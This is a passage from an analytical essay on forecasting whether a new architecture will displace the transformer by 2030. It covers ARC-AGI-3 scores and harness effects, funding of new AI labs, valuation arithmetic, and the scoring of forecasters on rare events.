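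Adoption in a leading model would count for more than a published test, because a laboratory risks a full training run on its choice. It still isn't conclusive, since MiniMax adopted linear attention and then dropped it. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how differently three signals could affect the running example:

| Signal by the end of 2028 | Probability if a shift is coming | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
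|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's developers report a win in small matched tests | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| An independent team confirms an advantage that grows with scale | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| A model that is not a transformer ranks among the five leaders | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |

The first signal has already appeared, and it is weak because it is common. Researchers have proposed alternatives to attention since at least 2018, and by mid-2023 none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. A forecaster shouldn't multiply the three ratios, because a design that reaches the top five will usually have passed the earlier tests. She should also update when a signal fails to appear. If there is no independent confirmation by the end of 2028, the likelihood ratio on these numbers is 40/80, which would lower a 20% probability to 11%.

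### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

One benchmark is designed to measure something close to a breakthrough in sample efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a few simple actions, such as key presses and clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then apply that knowledge to a series of harder levels.

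The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level, h, is the upper-median number of actions among those who finish it, which means the third-best result if four or five people finish. If a model finishes the level in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the games, gives this as the official scorer's formula. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for it, and an unfinished level gets zero. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels gets at most 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across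 games.

The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so the model scores at least about 4% on any level it finishes. An average below 1% therefore means the model failed most levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model's internal computation does not add to the count, however long it takes.

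### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

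The March figure reflects a later change in the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. At the time, the baseline was the second-best of ten players.

The set-ups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results and treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies.

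Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two set-ups. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW corrects that comparison and admits to having published it too. With the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

### Scaffolding, prior training or faster learning

The harness accounts for part of the highest score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. The official harness had been discarding its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Astra shows the same effect, scoring 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard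 harness at maximum reasoning.

The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects a harness built for the benchmark. A tailored harness can contain its designer's understanding of a game. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Better memory lets customers do more with Astra, but it doesn't mean the underlying model learned more from its training data. Better memory also explains little of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because those models all used ARC Prize's common set-up.

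Prior training could explain much more of that rise. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on successful solutions, so the model has less to work out during the test. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

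The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, as The Decoder notes, and a separate test suggests that its gains were narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score implied. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out later, so OpenAI had even more time to prepare for the format.

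The argument that Astra learns faster is based on how many actions it takes. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize interprets action efficiency as a measure of how much experience a player needs. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called the model a step change in how efficiently it learns.

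That fairly describes how Astra picks up an unfamiliar game, but it is generous because the score doesn't count computation, so Astra can consider many possible moves before choosing one. Byrnes's question about whether imagined moves count as experience applies here too. Part of the rise also comes from models solving more games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people to solve games.

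The 2030 question defines sample efficiency in terms of training text, which none of these results measure. ARC-AGI-3 puts no limit on what a model has read or practised beforehand, so Astra's result should barely change the forecast for a tenfold gain. A better test would be to train two models on the same text by different methods, then give them the same unfamiliar games and the same harness. Any consistent difference in the number of actions they take would come from the training method.

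### Two readings of fast progress

Rapid improvement on benchmarks could lower both forecasts by making a new approach less necessary. OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before answering, made the breakthrough on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* credits that method and doesn't mention a change of architecture. Larger language models had made little headway on the benchmark from 2019 to 2024, and someone could reasonably have concluded then that it needed a different architecture.

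The need for better sample efficiency could weaken in the same way. Epoch AI found that training datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have ten times as much data in about 2.3 years. Epoch AI also thought synthetic data and other media could make up for a shortage of human text. If the extra data were equally useful, few laboratories would want to pay for an expensive method that needed only a tenth of the data.

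The opposite reading is that better models will help researchers find a new approach sooner. In one test that let Astra write and run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. A model that can do this might also write and test new kinds of layers, and Epoch AI lists automated research among the credible reasons current trends might break. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Architecture research gives slower and more ambiguous feedback, because a design that performs well in small runs may not do so in large ones.

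The two readings can cancel out. If progress reduces the need for a new architecture, rapid improvement might have a probability of 0.60 when a shift is coming and 0.75 when it isn't. Observing rapid improvement would then lower the estimate in the running example from 20% to 17%. If better models speed up the search for a new architecture, the two probabilities might be reversed, and the estimate would rise to 24%. A forecaster who finds both readings equally plausible averages the probabilities, gets 0.675 in each case, and stays at 20%.

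She can learn more from what laboratories do with better models. If they use the models mainly to produce training data and practice problems, that supports the first reading. More frequent large matched tests of new architectures would support the second, even before any new design wins.

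## Updating on investment

Most AI investment pays for data centres and chips, which laboratories use mainly to train and run attention-based models. Far less goes to new laboratories that want to replace part of the current approach. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, raised $1 billion in October 2026 without a product. Forecasters need to treat these two kinds of spending separately because data centres can both help and hinder a new design, while money for new laboratories pays directly for more attempts.

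### Data centres and the hardware lottery

Spending on hardware can protect an established design from better rivals. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), for example, attributes the rise of neural networks partly to graphics processors. Good ideas that suit the hardware badly can look like failures for years.

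Transformers suit those chips very well. During training, an attention layer can process all the tokens in a passage at once as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. An older recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next, so much of the chip sits idle. (Newer recurrent and state-space designs reduce this problem by processing text in chunks.)

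Suppose a new design needs half as much arithmetic as a transformer, but existing software lets it use only 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 50% for the transformer. Training the new design then takes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 units of time, which is 25% longer than the transformer's 1/0.5 = 2. If engineers rewrote the software so that the new design reached 40%, training would take only 1.25 units, but somebody would have to pay for the rewrite before anyone could see that benefit.

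Hooker also warned that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue research ideas the chips don't suit. *Beyond Moore's Law* applies this warning to diffusion language models, which developers might neglect because the hardware suits transformers better. These models are a weak example of an architecture shift, because they are often transformers too.

One reply to Hooker is that researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The hybrids also show that current hardware is not very restrictive. NVIDIA sells the chips that most transformers run on, and its own Nemotron models consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers.

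A large stock of chips also makes experiments easier to run. The largest run in the xLSTM study took 8.5 × 10^22 operations. A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do that many in about 35 minutes. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the same cluster for 29 days. With that many chips, a medium-sized test takes very little of a leading laboratory's computing time, but a full-scale run of an unproven design is still a major commitment.

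These effects work in opposite directions, and heavy spending on data centres is likely whether or not a shift is coming. If the probability of such spending is 0.85 with a shift coming and 0.90 without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.94, and the probability of a shift in the running example falls only from 20% to 19%.

### What the rival laboratories have raised

Five new laboratories illustrate the other flow of money:

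| Laboratory | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October | Models that need much less data and computation |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn by trial and error in simulations |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models, which predict what will happen in an environment |
| Core Automation | Sought $500 million to $1 billion in January 2026 | New learning algorithms, and architectures that scale better than transformers |
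| Oak Lab | No sum announced at its launch in July 2026 | Agents that keep learning from their own experience |

Flapping Airplanes itself announced its latest raise of $1 billion, but the valuations of $1.5 billion in January and $6 billion in October come from press reports (EconoTimes, *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation*, 2026). The company has been writing its own version of the software that runs NVIDIA's chips (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). According to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, the software can mix tasks limited by memory with tasks limited by arithmetic, so the chip is idle less often. If this works as the founders claim, it could help with the software half of the hardware lottery.

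David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence. He compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn without it, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The $1.1 billion round valued the company at $5.1 billion. In September 2026, the company hired six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

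LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). A co-founder has said the company is still at the research stage, and it has disclosed no product plans or timetable (Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic report relaying TechCrunch).

Jerry Tworek's Core Automation has launched since it sought funding. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes its plans but gives no funding figure. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that they eventually want to use 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, to run a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans as it operates.

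Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable and AMI have together raised about $3.3 billion. Adding Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion brings the total to $6.3 billion. Stanciuc also mentions Mirendil, which raised $200 million, and Flourish, which was reportedly seeking about $500 million. Another start-up, Emulate, was in talks for up to $700 million in September (Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). If Flourish and Emulate raised these amounts in full, and Core Automation got the full $1 billion, the total for all eight companies would be about $8.7 billion.

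Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year that ended in June 2025. That is 24 times what Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable and AMI have raised in total, and nine times the total under the most generous count. The comparison overstates the imbalance in effort because it leaves out research on alternatives inside large companies, such as the hybrids from Alibaba and Moonshot.

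The two flows also overlap. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Google and NVIDIA have both invested in Ineffable, so some of their money will presumably come back to them as revenue. Ineffable is also trying to make its new approach work on the same hardware as everyone else's.

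Only part of the $3.3 billion pays for work on the two breakthroughs as defined for 2030. Flapping Airplanes is clearly trying to improve sample efficiency. Ineffable could succeed with a system that needs enormous amounts of simulated experience, which would not be evidence about learning from text. AMI could succeed with models made of transformer layers. Core Automation has the most direct plan for both breakthroughs, since Tworek also wants to cut data needs a hundredfold, but the company has not announced how much it raised.

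### What a valuation implies

It is tempting to read investors' confidence from the price they pay. Suppose Flapping Airplanes would be worth $500 billion if it achieved its breakthrough and nothing otherwise. At the January valuation of $1.5 billion, an investor breaks even on average if the probability of success is

1.5/500 = 0.3%

The investor could therefore think the company has a 99.7% chance of failing and still be making a fair bet. The $500 billion figure is an assumption, though the founders have encouraged large estimates. According to UA.News, Asher Spector thinks a model that is a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy.

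The simple division leaves out two costs. The company will probably sell new shares later, which dilutes the early investors, and they will want a return for waiting. A fuller version is

p = V × (1 + d)^t / (s × W)

where V is today's valuation, W is the company's value if it succeeds, s is the share of the company that today's owners still hold then, d is the yearly return they require and t is the number of years. If they keep half of the company and want 30% a year for five years, the break-even probability is 1.5 × 3.71/(0.5 × 500), or 2.2%.

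Investors can also profit from lesser successes, which lowers the figure further. World Labs, founded in 2024 by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes. In September 2026 the chip company AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, up from a valuation of about $5 billion early in the year (InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026)). Its investors stand to make a good return even though no new architecture has displaced the transformer.

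If investors gave Flapping Airplanes a 25% chance of a similar sale after two years, that prospect would be worth 0.25 × $8.2 billion / 1.3², or $1.2 billion. The chance of a breakthrough would then have to justify only the remaining $0.3 billion, and the break-even probability would drop from 2.2% to about 0.4%. At a 31% chance, the prospect of a sale would justify the entire valuation.

The company's chip software could also pay off without any gain in sample efficiency. Stanciuc reports that Spector told Bloomberg 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". For a customer that spends $80 billion on data centres, a 10% improvement might be worth up to $8 billion, more than the company's October valuation. Some of the $6 billion may therefore be a bet on compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency.

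The fourfold rise since January therefore doesn't mean that investors think a breakthrough is four times as likely. They may expect a larger payoff or think a sale is more likely. A valuation also normally includes the cash a company has just raised. Private valuations tend to be too high because they price every share like the newest ones, which often carry extra rights, such as being repaid first. Gornall and Strebulaev, in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), estimated that the reported valuations of 135 US start-ups valued at over $1 billion were on average 48% above fair value.

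Competition can push the price up further, because the most eager investor sets it. Two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet Silver before Ineffable's round, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. People were already speculating that Core Automation's valuation would pass $5 billion when it was only a few weeks old (Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026)). A laboratory that young has few results to judge, so the price must depend largely on its founder's reputation.

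Some investors may also be hedging. GV's *Better Wings* argues that true intelligence requires new approaches, not just larger clusters. Alphabet owns both GV and Google, which trains Gemini on very large clusters, so Alphabet gains whichever view is right.

Finally, investors also pay for the chance of a breakthrough after 2030. Cahn's horizon of five to ten years for the research at Flapping Airplanes would put most of the payoff after that year. So even if we knew what probability of success the investors had in mind, it would be too high for a forecast that closes at the end of 2030.

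### More effort and a higher rate

A valuation is weak evidence of what investors know, but the money can still make a breakthrough more likely by paying for research. In the constant-rate model, a 20% probability over four years corresponds to an expected 0.223 replacements, since 1 − exp(−0.223) = 20%. If research effort grows by a factor m, a common assumption is that the rate grows by m to some power λ:

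P = 1 − exp(−0.223 × m^λ)

If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. A lower value means that some of the additional work is wasted, perhaps because several teams try the same idea or because the best researchers were already working on the problem. The running example changes as follows:

| Growth in effort | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| 3 times | 24% | 32% | 49% |
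| 10 times | 30% | 51% | 89% |

A group's share of total research matters as much as its growth. Suppose new laboratories did 10% of all research on alternative architectures last year, and large companies and universities did the rest. If the new laboratories triple their work and nobody else changes, total effort grows only 1.2 times. The forecast then moves by one to three percentage points, even though the reported funding tripled.

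If tripling effort takes two years to produce results, the higher rate applies only to the second half of the period. With λ at 0.5, this delay lowers the probability from 32% to 26%.

Economists have tried to measure λ in other fields. In *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent-R&D Ratio* (1993), Samuel Kortum gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the response of patents to research spending. If effort tripled, those values would raise the probability in the running example to between 22% and 35%. However, most patents are for small inventions, so the range may not apply to a single rare one like a new leading architecture.

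*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The problem got harder as the number of researchers grew, so progress would presumably have slowed without the extra researchers. The study therefore doesn't show that extra effort achieves nothing, as people sometimes claim. It is a better reason to expect the next architecture to need more work than the transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues found that the 2017 switch to the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gained since then, which fits that idea, though it is only one case.

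The new laboratories may also duplicate one another's work. Silver and Sutton co-wrote a paper predicting that agents will come to learn mainly from experience, and each now runs a laboratory based on that idea. If the idea is wrong, both could fail. Five laboratories with unrelated ideas would raise the probability more than five with the same idea, and λ represents this difference only crudely.

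### Asking experts about funding levels

An organiser could avoid guessing λ by asking panellists to give probabilities at several funding levels. Energy researchers have done this for years. In *Advanced solar R&D* (2009), Baker, Chon and Keisler set technical targets for solar cells and asked experts how likely researchers were to reach them at stated funding levels.

For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith questioned 18 solar experts, 14 of whom gave detailed estimates under four policy scenarios. Most thought research spending would be the most effective way to raise the efficiency of solar panels, and installation subsidies the most effective way to lower their price. The same distinction might hold in AI, where buying more chips makes transformers cheaper to use but research funding seems more likely to produce a different architecture.

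The solar experts were too pessimistic. Only seven of the 18 thought it more likely than not that any solar technology would cost 30 cents a watt by 2030, but market prices for panels fell to about that level by 2019. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues checked old forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. Both the experts and the statistical models had underestimated progress in almost every case, though the models did better overall.

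This gives little reason to raise an architecture forecast. Solar panels became cheaper through many small improvements and a huge increase in production, which is closer to how the transformer has developed than to how it might be replaced. It is also hard to check whether experts understand the effect of funding itself. If funding triples, the organiser can score the answers for tripled funding, but she never learns what would have happened without the increase.

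The answers are still useful, because they reveal how strongly each panellist thinks money matters. Suppose one says 20% at current funding and 26% if it triples. Her implied rate rises by a factor of

ln(1 − 0.26)/ln(1 − 0.20) = 1.35

and since 3^0.27 = 1.35, her λ is 0.27. A panellist who said 20% and 60% would have a λ of 1.29, which means that she expects tripled funding to more than triple the rate. She might have a reason, such as a minimum budget below which nobody can test a design at full scale, but the organiser should ask for it. The question also has to specify whose funding triples. "Investment in AI" could mean data centres, and a panellist who read it that way might reasonably lower her answer.

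### Counting the same money twice

A forecaster should adjust only for funding that the earlier estimate didn't already include. Experts who answered a survey in September 2026 knew about Ineffable and AMI, and many probably expected more funding rounds like theirs. If a panellist expected effort to grow 2.5-fold and it actually triples, she should adjust for a factor of 3/2.5, or 1.2. With λ at 0.5, her 20% estimate should rise to about 22%. Adjusting for the full threefold increase would raise it to 32%.

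The starting probability has the same problem. A constant rate based on the years since 2012 already includes the growth in research over that period, at least on average. If a forecaster has used Davidson's adjustment for growing research, which raised one estimate from 18% to 31%, raising the estimate again for laboratories that are part of that growth would count them twice.

Funding rounds are also not fully independent of each other, because some share investors. Sequoia, Index Ventures and NVIDIA invested in both Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable, and Index was due to help lead Emulate's round. A few firms that share a belief in new approaches could account for much of the boom.

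Funding can still be evidence of a coming shift, apart from the work it pays for, because investors may have seen unpublished results. If a large round is 1.2 times as probable when a shift is coming as when one is not, learning of the round raises a 20% estimate to 23%. A forecaster can then add the effect of the funded work without double counting, provided that the 1.2 reflects only what the investors might know. The two effects are difficult to separate in practice, and the ratio is probably close to 1 for laboratories that are only a few weeks old.

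### Automated research as extra effort

Software that does research would increase research effort without hiring anyone. Core Automation says it wants to build the world's most automated AI laboratory, starting with its own research. It expects small teams with capable AI agents to do work that used to take whole organisations. The company's launch included no evidence that its agents have found a better architecture.

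The gain depends on which parts of the work get faster. Suppose researchers spend half of their time writing code and the other half waiting for training runs. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the speed. If a 1.8-fold speed-up raised the rate of breakthroughs by the same factor, the probability in the running example would rise from 20% to 33%. With λ at 0.5, it would rise only to 26%.

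With faster coding, researchers would have more ideas ready to test on the same chips, so the supply of computation would matter more. This is one way that spending on data centres could help a rival to the transformer. But a laboratory can also use its agents to improve training data or make existing models cheaper, and those projects have quicker and more certain rewards.

Researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to discount a laboratory's own estimate of how much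 AI speeds up its work.

Sarma and colleagues describe the view that current systems can't make the conceptual leap to a new architecture. If that is right, automation helps with testing and engineering but doesn't increase the supply of ideas. In the three-step forecast, with illustrative values of 50%, 40% and 50%, agents might then raise only the second step, the chance that an existing idea works at scale, from 40% to 55%. The product would rise from 10% to about 14%. A forecaster who expects agents to produce ideas as well should also raise the first step. She should look for evidence in new designs that other teams have tested, because the amount of code agents write doesn't show whether they can produce new ideas.

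## Checking accuracy when most events never happen

Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance that a new architecture will replace the transformer by the end of 2030, and another gives 10%. If no replacement happens, both will have favoured the correct outcome, and the result will barely show who judged the field better. This will be the usual result, because most proposed breakthroughs fail to arrive by any given date. An organiser who wants to know which forecasters to trust has to score them on many questions, most of them about other topics.

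### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

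| Forecast | Brier score if the event fails | Brier score if it happens | Log score if the event fails | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | −0.02 | −3.91 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance is 2%, saying 10% worsens her Brier score by (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, on average.

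The Brier and log scores treat extreme forecasts very differently. If an event happens, a forecast of one in a hundred gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of one in a million gets almost 1. Their log scores are −4.6 and −13.8. The log score therefore seems better for rare events, although a single careless forecast of 0% can permanently ruin a forecaster's record if the event happens, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

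The gap between two people's log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. Suppose one person said 2%, the other said 10%, and an organiser thought them equally likely to be right. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, in favour of the person who said 2%, and the organiser's probability that this person is right rises only to 52%. If the event happens, the ratio is 5 in favour of the person who said 10%, and the organiser's probability for that person rises to 83%.

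Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters. Anyone could get a better score than either by answering 2% to a long list of questions about events that never happen. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that each adjustment adds uncertainty, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison. The article also quotes a forecaster who pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. For the same reason, the winner of a large tournament between people has usually had some luck.

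### Twenty events instead of one

Now suppose the two forecasters assign their 2% and 10% probabilities to each of 20 independent events. The probability that none of them happens is 0.98^20, or 67%, if 2% is right, and 0.90^20, or 12%, if 10% is right. If none happens, the result therefore favours the lower figure by about 5.5 to 1, roughly as strongly as a single event happening would favour the higher figure.

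To reach a ratio of 20 to 1, the organiser would need about 58 events on average if 2% is right. Far fewer are needed when the probabilities are less extreme. Forecasts of 30% and 70% differ by the same factor in odds as 2% and 10% (about 5.4), but about nine such questions would be enough.

Real forecasters often differ by less than this. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best bot in a tournament on 122 questions. The professionals did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

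These calculations all assume independent events, but breakthroughs in one field aren't independent. They share researchers, chips and funding, and one discovery can make several others possible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research is entering a fertile period in which each of 20 breakthroughs has a 42% chance, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each breakthrough still has an overall probability of 10%, as before, but because they tend to fail together, the probability that none happens is 53% instead of 12%. If all 20 fail, the result now favors an estimate of 2% over one of 10% by only 67/53, or about 1.25 to 1.

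### The record on AI benchmarks

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its September 2025 assessment of the 38 questions whose answers were known. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

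| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

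The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

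Other contests produced similar results for the two groups. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated benchmark progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

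LEAP's panel made the same kind of error more recently. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

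A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved.

The objection makes the result weaker evidence of progress, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and developers test many models. But the panel was forecasting the best score, which the institute says will be at least 33% for 2026, so its forecast of 14% was too low regardless of GPT-5.2's underlying ability.

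Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were also nearly exact for a test of machine-learning research tasks, but seven points too high for a software benchmark, 13 points too low for a computer-use benchmark, and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity benchmark.

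Half of these respondents thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would arrive by 2030. Expecting such fast progress may explain why the group did better than the tournament's participants, but respondents who expected such machines later were about as accurate as the rest. It probably also helped that they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three.

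Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the number of research papers and the growth of computing power. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution, which gives every value in the allowed range an equal chance. That is a low standard, and the forecasts' average log score was well below what is usual on Metaculus. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers for scientific simulations, so they are poor evidence about AI.

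### Forecasts of spending and revenue

Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to figures Hadshar compiled with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The result for the earliest year of a similar Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, was $178 million. That is about five times the superforecasters' figure and three times the experts', although the two questions may count costs differently.

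The tournament's forecasters also expected slow growth after 2024. Superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6% to 11% a year, and experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%. Part of this gap arises because the tournament's forecasts run to 2050 and nobody could sustain 91% a year for that long, but the longer period can't explain the error for 2024.

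The participants' written reasons help explain it. Some thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets, or a shortage of text to make larger models pointless. People who gave higher figures pointed to competition between well-funded companies, and their reasoning proved more accurate.

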